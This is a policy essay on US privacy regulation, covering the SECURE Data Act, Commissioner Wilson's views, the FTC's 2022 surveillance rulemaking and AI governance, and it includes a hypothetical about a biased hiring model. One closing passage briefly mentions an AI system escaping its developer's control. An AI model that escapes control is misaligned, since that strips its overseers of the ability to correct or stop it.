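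Some Republicans were uneasy too. Kat Cammack of Florida said people should have to opt in before companies share their data, Roll Call reported, and Cliff Bentz of Oregon admitted that he scrolls through privacy policies and automatically clicks "yes". Wilson had described the same sense of resignation in her March 2020 speech.

House Democrats object most strongly to preemption. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, said that under the bill Maryland could no longer ban the sale of sensitive data and Californians would lose the ability to delete their data from all data brokers in one step. He also expected the bill to invalidate state laws on wiretapping, robocalls, data breaches and children's online safety. Paul, Weiss' *The SECURE Data Act* warns that the clause could preempt duties developed by state courts as well as statutes. People often rely on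 those court-developed duties when they sue after a data breach.

Some of these losses are less certain than Pallone suggested. The Future of Privacy Forum expects state-by-state litigation over preemption. California's privacy law might partly survive because it also covers data about employees and business contacts, which the federal bill leaves out. But broad wording would give companies a plausible defense in many cases, and states might have to spend years in court defending their laws.

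Fitzgerald overstates when she says the bill is weaker than the weakest state law. Iowa and Utah have no data minimization rule. Elsewhere in her testimony, she says only that the bill is weaker than nearly every state law. The bill would also give rights to people in states without a comprehensive privacy law. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chairs the subcommittee, stressed their situation at the hearing.

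The two sides also disagree about enforcement. Crenshaw says that plaintiffs have filed more than 4,000 suits over cookies and similar web tools under state wiretapping laws, many of which date from the era of telephone eavesdropping. This supports Wilson's fear that private suits can take policy in directions that legislators never intended. Regulators rarely pursue individual complaints, though, so a consumer would have little recourse under the bill if a company ignored a deletion request. The 45-day cure period weakens public enforcement too. Fitzgerald cites Texas's suit accusing the insurer Allstate of secretly collecting and selling drivers' location data. Under the SECURE Data Act, a company in that position could avoid penalties by fixing the problem in time, even though it had already sold the data.

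The bill falls short of the standard Wilson set at Duke, where she tied preemption to strong rights and "robust and accessible remedies". It offers most of the usual rights, but its limits on data collection are weak and people could not enforce their rights themselves. The ADPPA met her standard better, although it allowed the private lawsuits she had opposed.

### Where the bill stands

The SECURE Data Act still appears to be in committee as of December 2026. In late August, LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB8413* (2026), listed it as pending before Energy and Commerce, with no formal action since April, when it was referred to that committee and the Judiciary Committee. The June hearing was a first step, but no report of a committee vote has been found.

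All 11 sponsors are Republicans, and even Goodloe told the subcommittee that a privacy bill would need support from both parties to become law. Pallone said he was still open to a compromise similar to the earlier bills. There is little time left for one, because any bill that has not passed before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

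## Whether Congress or the FTC should set rules for data and AI

Wilson accepted case-by-case enforcement for isolated misconduct but thought Congress should address the market failures in data by statute. In her March 2020 speech, she added that value judgments about privacy are "best left to elected officials".

An industry-wide problem is a reason for general rules, but it doesn't settle who should write them, since an FTC rule can bind an industry too. Wilson's remark about elected officials is her reason for preferring Congress. How much tracking people should have to accept in return for free services is a political question, and voters can't remove FTC commissioners. But Congress confirmed in 1975 that the FTC could define unfair and deceptive practices by rule, so an FTC rule also rests on a decision by elected officials. The dispute is about how much rulemaking that decision authorizes.

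### One company at a time

Individual suits have achieved more than Wilson's distinction might suggest. In *Testimony of Samuel Levine*, Levine (2025) told senators what the FTC had won while he ran its Bureau of Consumer Protection, a post he left that January. These wins included the agency's first bans on sharing health data, location data and browsing histories, and its first ban on keeping children's data indefinitely to train AI models.

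But each of these bans binds only one company. In January 2024 the FTC announced an order barring X-Mode, a data broker, from selling sensitive location data. That December it had to bring a separate case against another broker, Gravy Analytics. It alleged that Gravy had bought and sold precise location data collected from mobile apps, and that the people tracked had been sorted into groups such as "Wisconsin Christian churchgoers".

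The problem is worse for practices that spread quickly. Levine cited an FTC study of "surveillance pricing", in which companies use personal data to work out how much each customer will pay. More than 250 companies were already working with pricing consultants, too many for the FTC to realistically sue if the practice is harmful.

Levine also complained that the FTC's powers were limited. The Supreme Court had cut them back further in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), holding that the agency could not use one of its main litigation powers to make companies repay consumers. Levine wants a much stricter statute than Wilson did, including a ban on using personal data to set individual prices, but they agree that the FTC needs a new law.

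### Her changing view of an FTC rule

In 2020 Wilson wanted the FTC to write privacy rules only as part of a new statute. By February 2021 she was less firm. At an event held by Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy center at the University of Colorado, she said she hoped Congress would act, but if it didn't, "maybe we do spend that time" on rulemaking. The privacy blogger Dissent (2021) reposted the quotation in *FTC Commissioner Wilson Signals Openness to Data Privacy Rulemaking* from EPIC, which had taken it from Politico.

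Wilson wrote in her August 2022 dissent that she had become willing to consider a Section 18 rule because Congress was doing nothing, but that she had stressed a rule would be far inferior to a law. A rule could not have met all her demands, since only Congress could extend the FTC's jurisdiction or displace state privacy laws across the board.

An FTC rule was therefore her fallback in case Congress failed to act. A House committee had approved ADPPA only three weeks before the FTC voted on the ANPR. Her vote against the ANPR was consistent with what she had said in 2021, because Congress finally seemed to be making progress.

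### Her dissent and the replies

In the ANPR, the FTC asked the public 95 questions on subjects from targeted advertising to the monitoring of workers. Wilson voted no mainly because she feared that opponents of ADPPA would use the rulemaking as an excuse to derail the bill, presumably by arguing that Congress could leave the matter to the FTC.

All three Democrats said they wanted Congress to pass a privacy law. Khan said the FTC would reconsider the rulemaking if Congress did. Slaughter argued that the agency shouldn't wait, because legislation was uncertain and a Section 18 rule takes years. Bedoya went furthest, promising not to vote for any rule that overlapped with ADPPA if it passed. With the commission split 3–2, his vote alone could probably have blocked such a rule. His promise was a good answer to the fear of duplicate rules, though it couldn't stop the bill's opponents from using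 the ANPR as a talking point.

Wilson also objected to changes the FTC had made to its rulemaking procedures in July 2021. Gans and Hausknecht report that she thought the changes reduced opportunities for public input and gave the chair too much control. Bedoya replied that the FTC would follow the procedure in federal law "to the letter". This doesn't quite answer her objection, which was about the agency's own procedures, but the statute still guaranteed the public a chance to comment and a hearing.

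Another objection was that the FTC had weak evidence that the practices it might regulate were prevalent. The agency needs such evidence before it can propose a Section 18 rule, and can draw it from its own past orders or other information that indicates a widespread pattern. Wilson wrote that the ANPR "wanders far afield" of areas where the agency had clear evidence of such a pattern. Noah Phillips, the other Republican commissioner, added that the FTC was contemplating bans on conduct it had never identified as unfair or deceptive. ICLE's *Executive Summary of FTC Commercial Surveillance ANPR Comments* also objected that the agency had not adequately defined "commercial surveillance", and R Street Institute's *Comments on FTC’s ANPR on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* argued that the scope went far beyond what Congress had authorized.

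Bedoya answered that the FTC was only asking questions, and that at this stage "breadth is a feature, not a bug". He was right about the law, since the FTC needs evidence that a practice is prevalent to propose a rule but not to issue an ANPR. Wilson had the better practical argument, because an agency that asks about so many practices will struggle to build a strong record on any of them. Phillips had supported several narrower ANPRs, including one from December 2021 on scammers who impersonate businesses and government agencies. The FTC turned that one into a final rule in 2024. Section 18 rulemaking is slow, but it can work when the target is narrow and the misconduct is obvious.

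Wilson also expected trouble in court, citing *AMG* and *West Virginia v. EPA*, a June 2022 decision in which the Supreme Court required "clear congressional authorization" for rules of vast economic and political significance. Slaughter drew a different lesson from *West Virginia*, where the Court had said that Congress would presumably not leave policy judgments to an agency with no "comparative expertise" in the subject. The FTC is widely seen as the country's leading privacy enforcer. Khan said Section 18 gave the agency clear authority. Their argument is persuasive for data security and misleading privacy claims but weaker for discrimination because, as Phillips pointed out, Congress had never made the FTC a civil rights enforcer.

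Finally, Wilson did not trust Khan. She wrote that the chair's public statements gave her no basis to believe Khan would try to keep the rules within the FTC's jurisdiction. Khan probably didn't reassure Wilson by writing in her statement on the ANPR that "core civil liberties and civil rights" were at stake. Distrust of one chair is a poor reason to deny an agency a power permanently, but the problem is more general, because FTC policy changes when its leaders do, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can replace them at will.

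### What became of the rule and of her prediction

The FTC held a public forum in September 2022 and collected comments, but never issued a final rule. Kelley Drye's *The FTC’s Privacy Rulemaking* had predicted in August 2022 that such a broad inquiry was unlikely to produce one soon. GALA's *Welcome to the New Federal Trade Commission*, which reviews rulemaking under Khan, lists the privacy rule among the unfinished projects. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market group, thinks the FTC has quietly abandoned the rule, because the agency's strategic plan for 2026–2030 doesn't mention commercial surveillance.

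Wilson's prediction about the courts was therefore never tested on this rule. But according to the Washington Legal Foundation, a federal judge in Texas struck down a Khan-era rule on merger filings because the FTC had not shown that the rule's benefits would reasonably outweigh its costs. A privacy rule would also have needed a cost-benefit analysis, covering a far larger part of the economy.

ADPPA also failed, as Wilson had feared, but there is little sign that the ANPR caused this. Pallone, then chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, responded to the ANPR by saying that Congress had a responsibility to pass a law. Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, said it underscored the urgency of bringing ADPPA to the House floor. ITIF's *FTC Announcement Highlights the Need for Federal Data Privacy Legislation* (2022) made the same argument. IAPP's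 *A View From DC* reported that the *Washington Post* was meanwhile urging Speaker Nancy Pelosi to hold a vote. The familiar disputes over preemption and private suits better explain the bill's failure.

Slaughter had warned that the worst outcome was for the FTC never to start a rulemaking and Congress never to pass a law. The FTC did start one, but consumers still have neither a rule nor a statute. Slaughter was right not to count on Congress, but Wilson was also right to doubt that this rulemaking would produce a rule. The way the rulemaking ended also supports Wilson's preference for a statute, since new FTC leaders could drop it unfinished without asking Congress.

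### What she said about AI

The ANPR covered AI as well as privacy. The FTC asked 12 questions about automated decisions and eight about discrimination by algorithms. It asked how common errors were in areas such as housing, credit and employment, and whether companies should have to certify that their systems met accuracy standards. It also asked whether to ban any system that produces discrimination, whatever data the system uses, and whether its authority over unfair practices would allow such a ban. As an example of discrimination by algorithms, it cited hiring software that had reportedly learned to prefer men.

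Six months earlier, in her February 2022 interview at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Wilson had rejected the idea of regulating AI and facial recognition, the National Law Review reported. She reasoned that new technologies need room to grow without government interference, and that the FTC could monitor abuses under Section 5 in the meantime. The article paraphrases her, so she may have put it more cautiously.

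She returned to the subject that June, when the FTC sent Congress a report on using AI to combat online harms such as fraud, fake reviews and hate crimes. Congress had asked the FTC to recommend laws that could advance this use of AI. The FTC instead urged "great caution", warning that the tools were often inaccurate or biased and gave companies a reason to collect more personal data. Wilson voted for the report and wrote a concurring statement. According to JD Supra's *The 13th Public Commission Meeting*, she strongly supported the report's conclusion that Congress should avoid laws that require or press companies to use AI to detect harmful content.

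Wilson had reservations about how the FTC had reached that conclusion. According to JD Supra, she and Phillips objected that staff had consulted no internet platforms and had relied heavily on the work of current FTC employees. They also thought the FTC sometimes treated AI tools as failures merely because they missed some harmful content, without asking whether the savings outweighed the misses. Both saw "prebunking", or warning people in advance about misinformation, as a threat to free speech when the information might turn out to be true.

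The commissioners also worried that following the report's advice could expose companies to lawsuits. The report called for human oversight of AI, but in a 2021 children's privacy case, human review gave the advertising exchange OpenX the "actual knowledge" that the FTC needed to obtain penalties. OpenX might have avoided paying them if it had relied entirely on software.

### A data law without an AI law

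Wilson wanted a broad law on data but, as far as the record shows, none on AI. Both positions fit her test that government should correct a proven market failure as narrowly as possible. She could cite years of research on what consumers don't know about data collection. AI was less familiar in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT was released. A data law would also govern much of AI even without provisions on it, because companies train and run many AI systems on personal data. ADPPA, which she praised that August, would have required the largest data companies to assess some of their algorithms for discrimination and other harms. She may have objected mainly to separate AI laws, rather than to every rule that affected AI.

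But AI can produce the same market failures. Job applicants usually can't tell how an employer's software scored them, which is an information asymmetry. They didn't buy the software, so the harm it does them is an externality. Wilson's argument for leaving room to innovate applies equally to online services that depend on personal data, and she still wanted a law for those. She had also said that case-by-case enforcement was the wrong tool for systemic problems. Her position was reasonable as a judgment about timing but would be hard to defend as a permanent rule.

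The FTC has since moved towards the approach she described. Its consumer protection director said in January 2026 that there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in its rulemaking plans, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026). In December 2025, the agency set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant that could produce fake reviews, because the order unduly burdened innovation. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* describes a return to Section 5 basics, focused on companies that make false claims about their AI products.

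The FTC's recent policy statement on AI accuracy fits Wilson's views less well. It followed an executive order on AI policy that President Trump signed in December 2025, and the FTC sought comments on it in July 2026, according to TechFreedom's *Comments FTC AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026). The order called for the FTC to explain when the ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. Cato Institute's *Public Comment re* questions whether Section 5 is an appropriate tool for preempting state law. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* argues that the legal analysis covers only companies' claims about their models, not the models' output. Wilson wanted Congress to set national standards. Her objection to the ANPR could also be made against an agency that displaces state laws by reinterpreting an old statute.

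### A hiring tool under three kinds of law

Suppose a data broker sells a software vendor the location and shopping histories of millions of people who never knowingly agreed to the sale. The vendor trains a model on the data to predict which job applicants will stay for at least a year, and sells the scores to employers as "unbiased". The model isn't given anyone's sex, but it learns that people who often stop at schools and pharmacies tend to leave sooner, and it gives women lower scores on average. One applicant also gets a low score because the broker has confused her with someone else.

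The table shows how far each approach would reach.

| Harm | Section 5 suit | FTC rule | Statute of the kind Wilson wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of the data | Stops this broker | Could stop all brokers, if the practice is prevalent | Could stop all brokers, with penalties for a first offense |
| False claim that the scores are unbiased | Covered | Covered, with penalties for a first offense | Left to Section 5 |
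| Lower scores for women | Disputed | Disputed | Covered only if Congress adds a ban on discrimination |
| Score based on the wrong person's data | Possibly covered | Covered if the rule sets accuracy standards | A right to correct data might help, perhaps too late |

Discrimination is the hardest harm to address under existing law. Bedoya noted that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers employers and employment agencies but doesn't directly address vendors of hiring technology, so a rejected applicant might have a claim against the employer but not the vendor. The Democratic commissioners thought the FTC's unfairness power could help fill this gap. Applicants can't reasonably avoid a score they don't know about, and losing a job is a substantial injury. But the FTC would have to show that the tool's benefits didn't outweigh the harm, and persuade a court that Congress meant to let it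 police discrimination.

An FTC rule could add a strong remedy, "algorithmic disgorgement", which the FTC asked about in its ANPR. It stops companies from profiting from unlawful practices related to their automated systems, so a company might lose its model as well as the data. Without it, a company could pay a fine and keep selling a product built on data it should never have had.

A privacy law like the one Wilson wanted would do most to prevent biased hiring tools at the point where personal data is sold. If it required real consent for those sales, a vendor would have far less data to train a tool on. The risk assessments she wanted might also uncover bias before the tool went on sale, if Congress made companies look for discrimination as well as privacy risks. But the law would do little to stop an employer from training a tool on its own past hiring decisions, which requires no purchased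 data and could produce a tool that repeats the employer's old prejudices.

The SECURE Data Act would help even less because it has gaps on employee data and on decisions with some human involvement. It might also displace some state rules on automated hiring, which could leave applicants in those states with less protection than they have now.

### AI risks that have little to do with personal data

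None of these approaches is designed for AI that helps someone attack a hospital's computers or make a biological weapon, or for an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Limits on personal data would barely affect these dangers. The FTC could sue a developer that lied about its safety tests, and perhaps one that injured consumers by releasing a system carelessly, but it would usually act after the harm had happened.

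Congress is considering these risks separately. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department instead of relying on the FTC, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas Wilson wanted a federal privacy law to do so.

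Her argument about the cost of a patchwork of state laws is weaker here, because only a few companies build such models and most can afford the lawyers. Her worry about one state governing the whole country is stronger. Training a different model for each state is much harder than adjusting a privacy notice, so the strictest state's safety rules could become national policy.
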